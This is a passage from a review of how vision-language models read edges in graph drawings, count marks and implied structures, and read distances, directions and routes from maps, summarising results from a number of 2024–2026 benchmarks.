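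GPT-4o read the edges of network-style diagrams better, but their nodes less well. A likely reason for the better edge results is that lines without arrowheads can't be reversed. In food webs, the arrows also run from the food to the animal that eats it, so a model that relies on knowing that foxes eat rabbits could easily reverse the pair, though the paper doesn't test this.

GPT-4o's edge scores were low even though the way the dataset was built probably favoured it. The model helped select the diagrams from more than 6,000 images, keeping only those it classified as clear enough to transcribe, and it drafted the reference graphs that people then corrected.

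Newer models still show the gap. *Visual Graph Reasoning via Knowledge Compilation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran several of them on VisionGraph's recognition tests. Models must give the number of nodes in the node test and the complete set of edges in the edge test.

| Model | Node count correct | All edges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | 14.3% |
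| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.7% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 73.2% | 0.7% |

These columns exaggerate the difference, because one wrong edge is enough to fail the edge test. Gemini 3.1 Pro may read most edges correctly and still fail on four graphs out of five.

*MVGRAPH* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which spreads a graph over several images, offers a fairer comparison. Each image shows 7 to 20 nodes, with labels such as E11 for nodes and R1 for edges. The drawings are clean, and a program checks that the nodes aren't too close together. In the reading test, seven models received two to eight images at once and had to list the nodes and labelled edges in each. No model reconstructed more than 47% exactly, and every model had a higher F1 for nodes than for edges.

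Other tasks in the benchmark use the same question for nodes and for edges. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two models with the highest average scores on these comparisons between images.

| Question | Qwen3.8-Flash: nodes | Qwen3.8-Flash: edges | GLM-5.3-Flash: nodes | GLM-5.3-Flash: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which are in every image? | 99.0 | 74.5 | 97.5 | 85.5 |
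| Which are only in this image? | 99.5 | 57.5 | 99.0 | 54.0 |
| Which disappeared between two images? | 99.0 | 65.0 | 97.0 | 65.5 |
| How many different ones are there in all? | 99.0 | 67.0 | 98.0 | 73.0 |

For the last question, the correct total averages about 33 for nodes and 40 for edges, so the number of items can't explain much of the gap. But to identify an edge, the model has to read three labels and connect them correctly, while a node has only one label.

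### Following a line

When a model gets an edge wrong in a graph-reading test, it may have misread a label, missed an arrowhead or failed to follow the line. Two benchmarks test line-following almost in isolation.

*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) tested models on circuit drawings in which wires run from numbered ports to between 4 and 10 components. The model had to name the component at the end of a given wire, and guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Most models did fairly well when every wire had its own colour, but they could then match the colours at the two ends without tracing the wire. When all the wires were the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 27% right. A person scored 99.5% on the standard version, in which each wire has one of five colours.

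Berman and Deng also estimated how crossings and distance affected the odds of a correct answer. On the single-colour drawings, each additional crossing reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds by about 41%, and each additional 100 pixels between the port and the component reduced them by about 57%. Each crossing reduced the odds even more for o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These estimates are rough because there were only 125 drawings and the models got few of them right. Distance was measured in a straight line, and the wire itself may be much longer. Most of the weaker models showed no clear effect of crossings, which suggests that they chose a component by its colour or position instead of following the wires.

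*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) tested models about a year newer. Each of its 6,192 basic images shows one continuous line with a coloured shape at every corner, and the model has to list the shapes in order. The researchers varied how often the line crosses itself, how winding it is and how many corners it has. A separate set of images adds short grey lines next to the path.

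| Model | Whole path correct | Shapes in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 82.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.5% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2% | 41.9% |

Crossings had the largest effect, lowering the share of shapes in the right position by 15 to 34 percentage points across all the models, depending on the number of crossings. Winding paths lowered it by 2 to 14 points and extra corners by 2 to 6. The grey lines also had a smaller effect than crossings, but their effect grew as the path passed more of them.

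The errors were concentrated at crossings, where the model has to choose between several ways to continue. GPT-5.4 listed every shape before the first crossing correctly in 97% of the images, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 75%, but accuracy dropped abruptly at the crossing. In a network drawing, following the wrong line at a crossing would produce an edge with a wrong endpoint. The scoring somewhat overstates the errors after a crossing, because a model that skips one shape puts all the later ones in the wrong position.

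More reasoning helped in some cases. On 480 hard images, GPT-5.4 got 47.3% of the paths right without reasoning, and GPT-5.4 Pro got 57.5% with it. The Pro model answered for only 60.4% of these images, but 95.2% of those answers were correct. The images it left unanswered were probably harder, so it might not have matched that accuracy on them with more time. Gemini 3.1 Pro used more than twice as many tokens when it chose its own amount of reasoning as it did at the low setting, but did slightly worse.

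Petrova and colleagues take their results as evidence against a general inability to follow lines. They think models can follow a path over long stretches but lose it where the picture becomes ambiguous. This explanation fits their data better than the "tunnel vision" account, at least for the two strongest models. But their task is easier than the circuit in that shapes divide the path into short segments, and the model can move from one shape to the next. An edge in a network usually has nothing between its ends, so the high scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 may not carry over to long edges that cross many others.

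### Crowded drawings and numbers on edges

Adding edges to a drawing usually creates more crossings and leaves less room for the numbers. *ProcVQA*, by Zinat, Abrar and colleagues, measured the effect with 118 diagrams of processes, such as treating a hospital patient. Software drew them all in the same style, so differences in fonts or colours can't explain the results. For trees and graphs, the model had to list every edge with its source, target and number. This is close to reading capacities, since an edge listed with the wrong number counts as wrong.

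The researchers sorted the diagrams into three density levels by their numbers of nodes and edges. The table shows the share of the true items that each model reported correctly.

| Model | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 99.4% | 99.0% | 91.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.9% | 96.8% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 93.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
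| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.1% | 77.8% | 37.3% |

Incorrect items also became more common in denser diagrams, and edge density had a larger effect than node density. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, the share of reported items that did not exactly match the diagram rose from 0.4% to 7.4% between the lowest and highest node density, and from 0.3% to 10.1% between the lowest and highest edge density. Zinat and colleagues call these items hallucinations, but their measure counts an edge with one misread digit the same as an edge that doesn't exist. Only 19 diagrams have the highest level of edge density, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

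Most models did worst on graphs in which several arrows can lead into the same node. Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking scored about 8 points lower on these than on trees, where each node has at most one incoming edge. The trees and graphs had similar numbers of nodes (12 and 13 on average), so the graphs' more complex connections are the likely cause. The models did well on diagrams made of simple chains, even though these had about 40 nodes each. But here they only had to report the nodes and their numbers, so the results are weak evidence of how well they read edges.

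*MVGRAPH* includes a maximum-flow task in which models must read a network's capacities from images and work out how much can flow from one node to another. Each network has about 12 nodes and 26 edges, spread over two to four images. DeepSeek-Flash answered correctly 15% of the time from the images and 100% of the time when Zhu and colleagues gave it the network as text. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 41% from images and 87% from text, and Qwen3.8-Flash scored 54% and 73%. The text version had already combined the images into one network, so the gap reflects the difficulty of combining the images as well as reading them.

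### Graph problems on altered images

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphVerse*, wanted a test that a model can't pass by simply copying the graph into text and solving it there. They took small pieces of real networks, including flight connections, social networks and molecules, and drew them with standard software. Then they changed the images in one of four ways:

- swapping or flipping square patches of the image, so that lines no longer join up
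- splitting the graph over two images, with the edges between the halves given in the text
- colouring the nodes, so that the model has to find the largest connected group of one colour and ignore the rest
- telling the model to recolour all the nodes on one side of a given node before it answers

The benchmark has 11 kinds of problem, two of which require comparing a pair of graphs. The researchers tested 19 models on 1,060 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 did best overall. These three models found all the common neighbours of two nodes in 86% to 89% of cases, which requires reading only the edges at those two nodes. They found the diameter, the longest of the shortest distances between any two nodes, in 57% to 64% of cases. Finding the diameter takes more calculation, and the answer can depend on edges anywhere in the graph. People scored 100% on both tasks. No model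 scored above 7% at finding the largest structure that two graphs have in common, compared with 84% for people.

In another trial, GPT-5.2 described the altered image and a text-only model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tried to solve the problem from the description. Together they found the common neighbours in 42% of cases, while GPT-5.2 alone did so in 87%. Finding common neighbours in a correct list of edges is easy, so the descriptions must often have lacked edges or other details that the question required.

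Sun and colleagues also score the steps that lead to an answer. A language model, GPT-5.1, compares each step with the true graph. The share of correct steps makes up 70% of the score, and the final answer makes up 30%. InternVL3-38B got none of the diameters right but scored 44.1 out of 100 on them, so about 63% of its steps matched the graph.

The researchers then sorted the wrong answers of three models by hand into perception, visual reasoning and text-based reasoning errors. On average, half were visual reasoning errors, and stronger models made fewer perception errors. They conclude that visual reasoning is now the main obstacle for the best models. That conclusion depends heavily on how they separate perception from visual reasoning. If a model fails to put swapped patches back together and so connects two nodes that have no edge between them, this report counts that as a perception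 error, because the model has a fact about the figure wrong. The alterations also make such failures far more common than in an ordinary diagram.

### Getting models to read edges better

TopoAgent, the system that Guo and colleagues built around GPT-4o, splits the task into smaller steps. Conventional image-processing software divides the diagram into regions and reads the text, and GPT-4o summarises each region. The system then determines whether the lines have a direction, makes a fixed list of nodes, and identifies the edges that start at each node, one node at a time. A final step checks the result without using the image again. It removes edges to nodes that aren't on the list and, if the lines have no direction, ensures that each edge is recorded in both of its cells in the matrix.

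Guo and colleagues' multi-step method raised GPT-4o's edge F1 from 32.8 to 45.8 on web-style diagrams and from 53.5 to 58.1 on network-style ones. With all the steps, the system still found only 49.9% of the true edges in web-style diagrams and 56.8% in network-style ones. Without the step that asks about one node at a time, those shares fell to 37.2% and 44.6%. The final check also helped, but it assumes that the whole graph is connected, so it could delete a correct part of a diagram that shows two separate networks.

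Training can do more. The 2026 study that reran VisionGraph also presents VGCompiler, a version of Qwen3-VL 8B that writes a program containing the graph and the calculation to perform on it. Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several programs and learns from their rewards. For a program that runs and produces a valid graph, the reward is

reward = C + C × O − 1

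where C is the accuracy of the recovered graph and O is the score for the final answer, both between 0 and 1. A perfect graph with a wrong answer earns 0, and so does a correct answer from a graph that is only half right. The model earns the full reward of 1 only if both are right, so it gains little from guessing answers without reading the figure.

After training, the model recovered every edge in 77.8% of VisionGraph's drawings, up from 0.7%, but it had trained on the same benchmarks and so had already seen drawings in that style. The F1 of the recovered graph also varied with the format in which the program stored it, from 76.5 for an adjacency matrix to 80.3 for a list of edges and 94.6 for a list of each node's neighbours. The last format makes the model go through the drawing node by node, as TopoAgent does.

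Wang and colleagues also tested VGCompiler on three kinds of diagrams that it had not been trained on. The table gives the F1 score of the recovered graph.

| Model | Metro diagrams | Delivery networks | Computer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.8 | 46.5 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1 | 49.1 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 39.7 | 31.7 | 42.7 |
| VGCompiler | 91.8 | 81.2 | 82.2 |

The small trained model read metro diagrams, delivery networks and computer networks much better than the large general models did. Much of what it learned therefore seems to apply to drawn graphs in general, although it made more mistakes on the delivery and computer networks than on the metro diagrams.

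## Counting: misread drawings and miscomputed counts

Some counting questions are about visible marks, such as the dots in a diagram or the bars in a chart. A model that finds each mark exactly once has almost finished counting, so most wrong counts of this kind are perception errors. Other questions are about things that a drawing only implies, such as the different routes between two nodes. A model can read every line correctly and still need a long calculation to count the routes, and the answer may be in the hundreds of thousands even for a drawing with only 20 nodes.

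### Skipped and double-counted marks

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of very simple visual tasks. In one, the model must count five to nine overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic rings. Models of the time scored 58% on the whole set. BlindTest is now close to solved, since ByteDance reports 98.6% for its 2026 model Seed2.0 Pro.

Photographs with many objects are harder. For *CountQA*, Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday scenes and counted the objects on the spot, where they could look at them from several angles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models they tested, gave the exact number for 42.9% of the 1,528 questions. It was right 60.3% of the time with up to five objects and 13.9% with more than 50. Its answer was within 10% of the true number for 58.3% of the questions, so some of its wrong counts were close.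 But that margin excludes every wrong count below ten objects, because an error of one is already more than 10%, and the median count in this dataset is nine.

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models count black dots and objects in two sets of photographs. The first column of the table gives the largest number of dots up to which a model's smoothed accuracy stayed at 80% or more. The other two give the percentage of exact counts for each set of photographs.

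| Model | Dots | Photos, 2–10 objects | Photos, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2 | 51.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 7 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7 | 12.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74.4 | 22.0 |

The two Gemini models count dots far better than the other models, but even they get only about half of the crowded photographs right. Some of the limits in the first column are very uncertain; Grok 4.20's, for example, could be anywhere from 3 to 20. Beyond its limit, every model mostly undercounted.

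To find out how the counts went wrong, the researchers also asked the models to count by marking. The model gave the coordinates of each object, a program drew a numbered tag there, and the model received the tagged image before answering. The researchers compared the tags with the known positions of the objects. In a photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags, all on apples, and answered 24. In the crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped about 29 of every 100 objects but tagged fewer than 2 of every 100 twice.

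This method works only for models that can point precisely. Claude Sonnet 5's tags missed 78% of objects, but it counted 72% of the dot images correctly without tags, so the misses probably came from imprecise coordinates rather than poor counting. If a tag lands too far from its object, the scoring records both a skipped object and a tag on nothing.

Marking rarely improved the counts. On the photographs with few objects, only Qwen3-VL 32B clearly improved, from 65.6% to 78.9%. On the dots, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 48% to 18%.

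A model can count an object twice when it loses track of which ones it has already counted. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 mini described shapes by vague positions such as "on the left side" and counted one ellipse twice. The paper's test images contain 19 shapes on average, and the model has to count those of one class, such as parallelograms. Claude Opus 4.7 counted the shapes of the requested class correctly in 72.0% of the images. But it counted all the shapes together correctly in 96.5% of the images, and it classified 95.9% of shapes correctly when shown them individually.

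These figures are not enough to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that most of the counting errors don't come from missing or misreading individual shapes. A model that misclassified 4% of shapes at random would classify all 19 correctly in only about 45% of the images, which is worse than Claude's result. Most shapes in an image look nothing like the target, so the real error rate per shape is probably lower, but misread shapes could still explain many of the wrong counts.

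In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers printed a number above every shape without changing the shapes, and all five models they tested improved, by 6 to 17.5 percentage points. Shading the shapes raised accuracy by only 1.7 points on average, and adding grid lines lowered it by 4.1 points, so adding marks isn't enough by itself. The numbers probably help by letting the model keep a list of what it has counted.

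Some counts go wrong even later, when the model turns its internal vectors into words. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, traced errors in seven models to this step and raised accuracy by up to 21% by training only the output layer. Jia and colleagues cite two newer studies, *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), as evidence that the right count can be present in a model's visual features even when its answer is wrong.

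### Answers supplied by expectation

Models sometimes give the usual number for a familiar object instead of the number in the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. Five models from early 2025 answered every question about the original images correctly. On the altered images, they were right 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers matched the expected answer for the original.

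Newer models still often give the expected number instead of the number shown. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of unaltered images but only 15.1% of altered ones, and nearly all its wrong answers were the expected number. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the normal images (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones.

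The numbers in CounterCount are mostly small, so difficulty with counting can't explain much of the drop. Of the wrong answers on altered images, 77% were the expected number. Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the expected number for about two-thirds of the images with something missing and for between a fifth and just over a third of those with something added. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points.

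Few diagrams have a well-known count, but game boards such as chessboards and Sudoku grids do. Vo and colleagues also tested models on game boards with one row or column added or removed. According to *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), GPT-4.1 got none of these boards right and GPT-5.2 got 35.7% right. ByteDance reports 77.4% for Seed2.0 Pro on Vo and colleagues' full benchmark, so this problem is shrinking, but more slowly than the difficulties BlindTest measured.

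An expectation can also come from the rest of the image. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. Models often gave the number that the pattern predicted for that cell. Models made a similar mistake in chart tests by He and colleagues, smoothing out a sudden spike in a line chart.

### Counting what a drawing implies

Some counting tasks require the model to follow lines to tell one thing from another. *ActiveVision*, a benchmark presented in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), includes five questions each on counting enclosed areas, connected pieces and tangled loops. At their highest reasoning settings, six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, each answered at most one of the five questions in each task correctly, and all six missed every question about loops. People answered nearly all of the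 questions correctly.

Other counts would remain difficult even if the model had a perfect list of the lines. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a loop, and a simple path is a route that visits no node twice. A square with a node at each corner has four spanning trees, because removing any one of its four edges leaves one, and two simple paths between opposite corners. Adding two nodes to make a 2 × 3 grid raises the number of spanning trees to 15, but the number of simple paths between opposite corners only to 4.

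The number of spanning trees follows from a formula called Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem:

number of spanning trees = det(L′), where L = D − A

A is the adjacency matrix, and D is a matrix with the number of edges at each node on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. L′ is L without one row and the corresponding column. For the square, L′ has the rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2), and its determinant is 4. A program needs on the order of n³ steps for a graph with n nodes. Counting simple paths belongs to a harder class of problems, called #P-complete, and has no known efficient general method.

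Yin Liu of Google used this contrast in *Seeing vs. Counting* (November 2026) to separate reading from calculation. Liu asked two counting questions about the same structure, one from an easier class of problem and one from a harder class, and called such pairs "complexity twins". For example, a 4 × 5 grid with some edges left out has 324,268 spanning trees but only 200 simple paths from the first node to the last. Counting the paths is harder in theory but gives a much smaller answer, so the pair helps show whether errors depend more on the type of problem or on the size of the answer.

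The main set has 392 questions about three kinds of image: grids of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 numbered nodes, pictures made of black and white cells, and small networks with or without arrows. Liu tested the main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low reasoning setting, in these ways:

| Input | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Image | Transcribe the figure, then work out the answer in words |
| Correct transcription as text | Work out the answer in words |
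| Image | Write a program that contains the transcription and computes the answer |
| Correct transcription as text | Write a program that computes the answer |

### Small drawings: right readings, wrong counts

Gemini 3.8 Flash got 144 of the 392 questions wrong when it reasoned in words from the image. In 115 of these cases its transcription was exact, so the errors were in its reasoning. The other 29 transcriptions each contained a mistake, but the model also got those questions wrong when it was given the correct text, so better reading alone might not have helped.

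A larger set of 921 questions gave an even clearer result. This time Liu used one transcription per image, independent of the question, and 378 of the 384 transcriptions were exact. Of the wrong answers, 389 came from calculation errors alone, one from a reading error alone, and 23 from both.

The model did well on questions that needed little calculation. It counted the connected pieces in the black-and-white pictures almost perfectly, although nearly every model in *ActiveVision* failed at the same task. A likely reason for the difference is that Liu's pictures have numbered rows and columns, so a model can write them out as 0s and 1s and count from the text.

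On the same grids, the model got 38% of the spanning-tree questions and 39% of the path questions right. The size of the answer strongly affected accuracy, and the median answer was 540,011 for spanning trees and 268 for paths. If the problem's complexity class had determined accuracy, the model should have done clearly better on spanning trees.

Across 721 questions about grids and networks, the odds of an exact answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fell by a factor of 2.38 for every tenfold increase in the correct answer. At that rate, a model that is right half the time at one size would be right about 30% of the time when the answer is ten times as large, and about 15% of the time when it is a hundred times as large.

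For answers of equal size, the model was somewhat less accurate on questions from the harder class. Its accuracy dropped to 50% at answers of around 800, compared with around 6,300 for the easier class. But this difference disappears if either the spanning-tree questions or the path questions are left out, and Liu didn't find it in two other Gemini models.

More reasoning helped a lot. Moving Gemini 3.8 Flash from the low to the high setting increased its token use from about 5,700 to about 27,400 per question and raised its 50% point from answers of around 1,600 to answers of more than a million.

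Telling the model which theorem to use generally did not help. In a separate test, it identified the type of problem correctly in 96% of cases, so its errors apparently came from carrying out such long calculations in words rather than from gaps in theory. All 288 attempts to count the spanning trees of a 6 × 6 grid in words failed, across all the models and settings Liu tried.

Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 63% of the 392 questions correctly from the image, and 93% when it could write a program to do the calculation. It read most small drawings well enough for this to work. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed only 42% of the images exactly, so many of its errors started with misreading the drawing.

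### Large grids: right programs, wrong readings

The pattern reversed for larger drawings. Liu asked 60 questions about 24 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 10 × 10 nodes, and the answers had up to about 37 digits. The results for programs are from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Method | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, any model tested | 0 of 60 |
| Program from the image in one request | 6 of 60 |
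| The same, with an explicit transcription step | 14 of 60 |
| Program from the correct text | 57 of 60 |

Given the correct list of edges, the model wrote programs that solved almost all the problems, including those from the harder class. Efficient programs exist for both classes when the grid is narrow, so the theoretical difficulty matters less here. When the model had to read the graph from the image, it often wrote a good program for the wrong graph. Among 101 failed programs that included the transcription step, 53 gave the right answer for a misread graph, and 9 gave a wrong answer for a correctly read one.

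The model also seems to have read the grids less accurately when it had to write a program in the same request. When it only had to transcribe them, it read 13 of the 24 exactly. If it had then written programs as successfully as it did from the correct text, it would have solved about 30 of the 60 questions instead of the 6 it did solve.

### Missed edges come in clusters

The model missed 38 of the 1,384 horizontal edges in the 24 grids but only 6 of the 1,393 vertical ones. When Liu rotated the images by 90 degrees, most of the edges it missed were ones that had become horizontal, so the errors depended on a line's direction on the page rather than on the particular edge.

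Altogether, the model missed 44 of 2,777 edges, or 1.6%. The average grid has about 116 edges. If the misses were independent, the formula for exact transcriptions would predict about

24 × (1 − 0.016)^116 ≈ 4

grids without a missed edge. Calculating this separately for each grid size also gives about 4. The model actually read 13 grids exactly, so all 44 misses were in the other 11, an average of four per grid.

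The misses were clearly clustered, so a transcription with one missed edge is likely to have others. Finding one mistake is good reason to check the whole transcription.

### A second reading from another angle

Liu's repair uses the fact that different views lead to different mistakes:

1. The model transcribes the upright image.
2. It transcribes a rotated copy.
3. A program keeps the edges that appear in both readings and leaves out those that appear in neither.
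4. For each edge that appears in only one reading, the model sees a small crop with just the two nodes and decides whether a line joins them.

The procedure never uses the correct answer, so it would also work on a drawing whose structure nobody has written down. In the first trial, the two readings differed on 207 pairs of nodes, or 8.6 per grid, and the model judged every crop correctly.

This method read 86 of 96 new grids exactly. Liu also tried two upright readings with the same crop checks, which read 57 exactly. The crop checks can only correct an edge if the readings disagree on it, and the two upright readings had 113 missed edges in common, compared with only 7 for an upright reading and one rotated by 90 degrees.

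Rotating the copy by 180 degrees also gave 86 exact grids, even though it leaves horizontal edges horizontal, so the gain must come mainly from a sufficiently different second view. The comparison with two upright readings is a little unfair, because Liu set the model's output to vary as little as possible. Repeated upright readings with more random variation might have caught more of the missed edges.

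Better readings also led to more correct answers. On the 96 new grids, the model solved 195 of 240 questions from the combined readings, 66 when it wrote a program from the image in one request, and 216 when it had the correct text.

Cutting the large image into sections did not work as well. The model read 13 of the first 24 grids exactly from the whole image, but only 1 with one way of dividing it and 7 with another. Crops seem more useful for checking a particular edge than for reading the whole drawing piece by piece.

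A program generated all of Liu's images. The grids are especially regular, with numbered nodes in rows and short straight edges that join only neighbours and never cross. They test whether a model notices a line, but hardly test whether it can follow one where many lines cross, a difficulty that caused many of the errors in other graph drawings. Liu also tried images that look like circuit boards, floor plans, transit maps and drawings on a desk. On these images, the model missed horizontal edges 4.7 times as often as vertical ones, and two readings with crop checks raised the number of exact transcriptions from 13 to 35 out of 48.

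Qwen3-VL is the only tested model that doesn't come from Google. Its accuracy also fell as the answers grew larger, but misreadings limited its accuracy on images even when the drawings were small. The finding that models read small drawings well and then miscount therefore applies mainly to the stronger Gemini models.

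## Reading distances, directions and routes from maps

To answer questions about a map, a VLM has to match colours and symbols to a legend, as it would with a chart, and follow lines from place to place, as it would with a graph drawing. A model can read every place name correctly and still be wrong about how far apart two towns are, which one is further north, or whether a road joins them.

### What a map adds

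A map's legend may explain dozens of symbols, line styles and fill patterns, while a chart's usually explains only a handful of colours. Several of a map's symbols and patterns can also cover the same spot, such as a footpath through a nature reserve in a flood zone. Names are also harder to match to what they describe. A river's name follows its bends, a region's name may stretch across half the page, and a label in a city centre may sit closer to a neighbouring building than to the one it names.

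Pyo and colleagues distinguish four topological relations. Two areas can share a border, one area can lie within another, two features can intersect (as when a pipeline crosses a river), and an area on one map can be equal to an area on another. To judge these relations, a model has to locate the outlines exactly. For example, a park that touches a district's boundary may lie within the district or only border it, depending on which side of the boundary it is on.

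Most maps have north at the top, so ignoring the north arrow usually causes no error. But if the arrow points to the right, the top of the page is west, and a model that assumes it is north will get every direction wrong by 90 degrees.

### From pixels to kilometres

As a formula, the conversion with the scale bar is

d = L × S / b

L is the length of the road on the map, b is the length of the scale bar, and S is the distance the bar represents. In the earlier example, the 60-pixel bar represented 2 kilometres, so a 210-pixel road was 7 kilometres long.

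Suppose a model measures the bar as 50 pixels instead of 60. It then gets 210 × 2 / 50 = 8.4 kilometres, which is 20% too long. Every other distance it reads from this map has the same percentage error. Areas are 44% too large, because the error applies to both length and width. But the error doesn't change which of two towns is closer, since both distances grow by the same factor.

A 10-pixel error in measuring the road matters less than the same error in measuring the scale bar. If the model measures the road as 200 pixels instead of 210, it gets 6.7 kilometres, which is about 5% too short, and the other distances on the map stay correct. Scale bars tend to be much shorter than the routes people ask about, so the model needs to measure them more carefully.

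Misreading the label on the scale bar can cause even larger errors. A model that mistakes feet for metres makes every distance 3.3 times too long. A written scale such as 1:50,000 is of little use to a VLM, because it relates real distances to distances on the printed map, and the model receives pixels with no physical size.

### Maps from real documents

Pyo and colleagues built *FRIEDA* from maps in 210 documents, such as geological surveys and planning reports. Its 500 questions are open-ended, and about 60% require two or more maps. A reader needs the legend for 83% of questions, place names for 73%, the compass for 27% and the scale for 9%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for three models from 2025.

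| Relation | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5, thinking | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 89.0 | 32.4 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| Equal | 89.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Intersect | 85.5 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 22.5 |
| Within | 88.1 | 35.3 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| Distance | 78.3 | 25.3 | 27.5 | 23.1 |
| Direction | 91.8 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 |
| All questions | 84.9 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 31.6 |

The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers removed 61 questions on which fewer than two-thirds of their annotators agreed with the reference answer. But even if people had got all 61 wrong, they would have scored about 76%, twice the best model's score.

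Models did far better on directions than on anything else, and lucky guesses explain only part of this. Each guess had a three-in-eight chance of being right, so Gemini would have scored about 71.6%, as it did, if it had read 55% of the directions correctly and guessed the rest. That 55% is still about twice its score on distances.

The researchers also sorted Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes on questions where all the annotators had agreed. In 26% of them, the model matched a colour or symbol to the wrong legend entry. In 24%, it failed to line up two maps with different scales or styles, and in 16% it confused two spatial relations, for example by placing an area within another that it only touched. Another 10% were mistakes with the scale, a large share given how few questions require using one. If an answer contained several mistakes, the researchers counted only the earliest, which inflates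 the shares for early steps such as legend reading relative to later ones.

The models' accuracy hardly changed in a second test that gave them an average of 9.5 maps from the same document, most of them irrelevant, so finding the right map was not the main difficulty.

*PlanBench-V* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a set of 223 urban and regional planning maps. A language model grades the answers from 0 to 2. On questions about spatial relations, the scores were 1.31 for GPT-4o, 1.30 for Claude Opus 4.7, 1.38 for GPT-5.4, 1.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.67 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

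The paper reports that the best model in its 2026 round had an overall score 27% higher than the best in its 2025 round. That figure depends on Qwen3.6-Plus, which may have had an advantage because an older Qwen model drafted the reference answers before planners corrected and rewrote them. Without Qwen3.6-Plus, the improvement is about 10%. I would also be careful about treating these scores as a measure of map reading. Three graduate students of urban planning scored 1.38 on a sample of 40 questions, and five of the six models in the 2026 round scored higher than that on the main test.

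### From symbols to navigation

*FRIEDA*'s questions combine several skills, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill failed. *CartoMapQA* (Ung, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) tests the skills in six separate tasks, with 2,251 questions about street maps of San Jose, Manchester and Melbourne. The table shows one result for each task. For route lengths, lower values are better, and the range covers short and long routes in metres and feet.

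| Task | Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say what an isolated symbol, line or area means | Accuracy | 65% | 61% | 64% |
| List all places of one type, such as restaurants | F1 | 89 | 81 | 85 |
| List places of several types at once | F1 | 67 | 71 | 64 |
| Name the two roads that cross at a marker | Accuracy | 60% | 42% | 34% |
| Estimate the length of a marked route | Average error | 42–55% | 32–52% | 33–70% |
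| Give directions for the shortest drive | Exact route | 18% | 28% | 34% |

In the first task, which offered five answers to choose from, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 82% of the point symbols but only 41% of the lines and 39% of the areas. Lines and areas are hard to recognise without their surroundings, so the model is probably better at recognising a road on a full map.

The researchers looked more closely at 50 of o1's route-length answers. The model read the number and unit on the scale bar correctly in 84% of them, and in 8% it tried to convert the scale to inches or centimetres. Even a few unit mistakes can account for much of an average error. If 8% of the answers were 3.3 times the correct length, they would add about 18 percentage points to the average error.

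Ung and colleagues argue that higher-level tasks, such as giving directions, depend on lower-level ones, such as identifying which street a marker is on. If Gemini 2.5 Pro locates each of two markers 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, it locates both 36% of the time. Its directions connected the two markers in 27% of cases.

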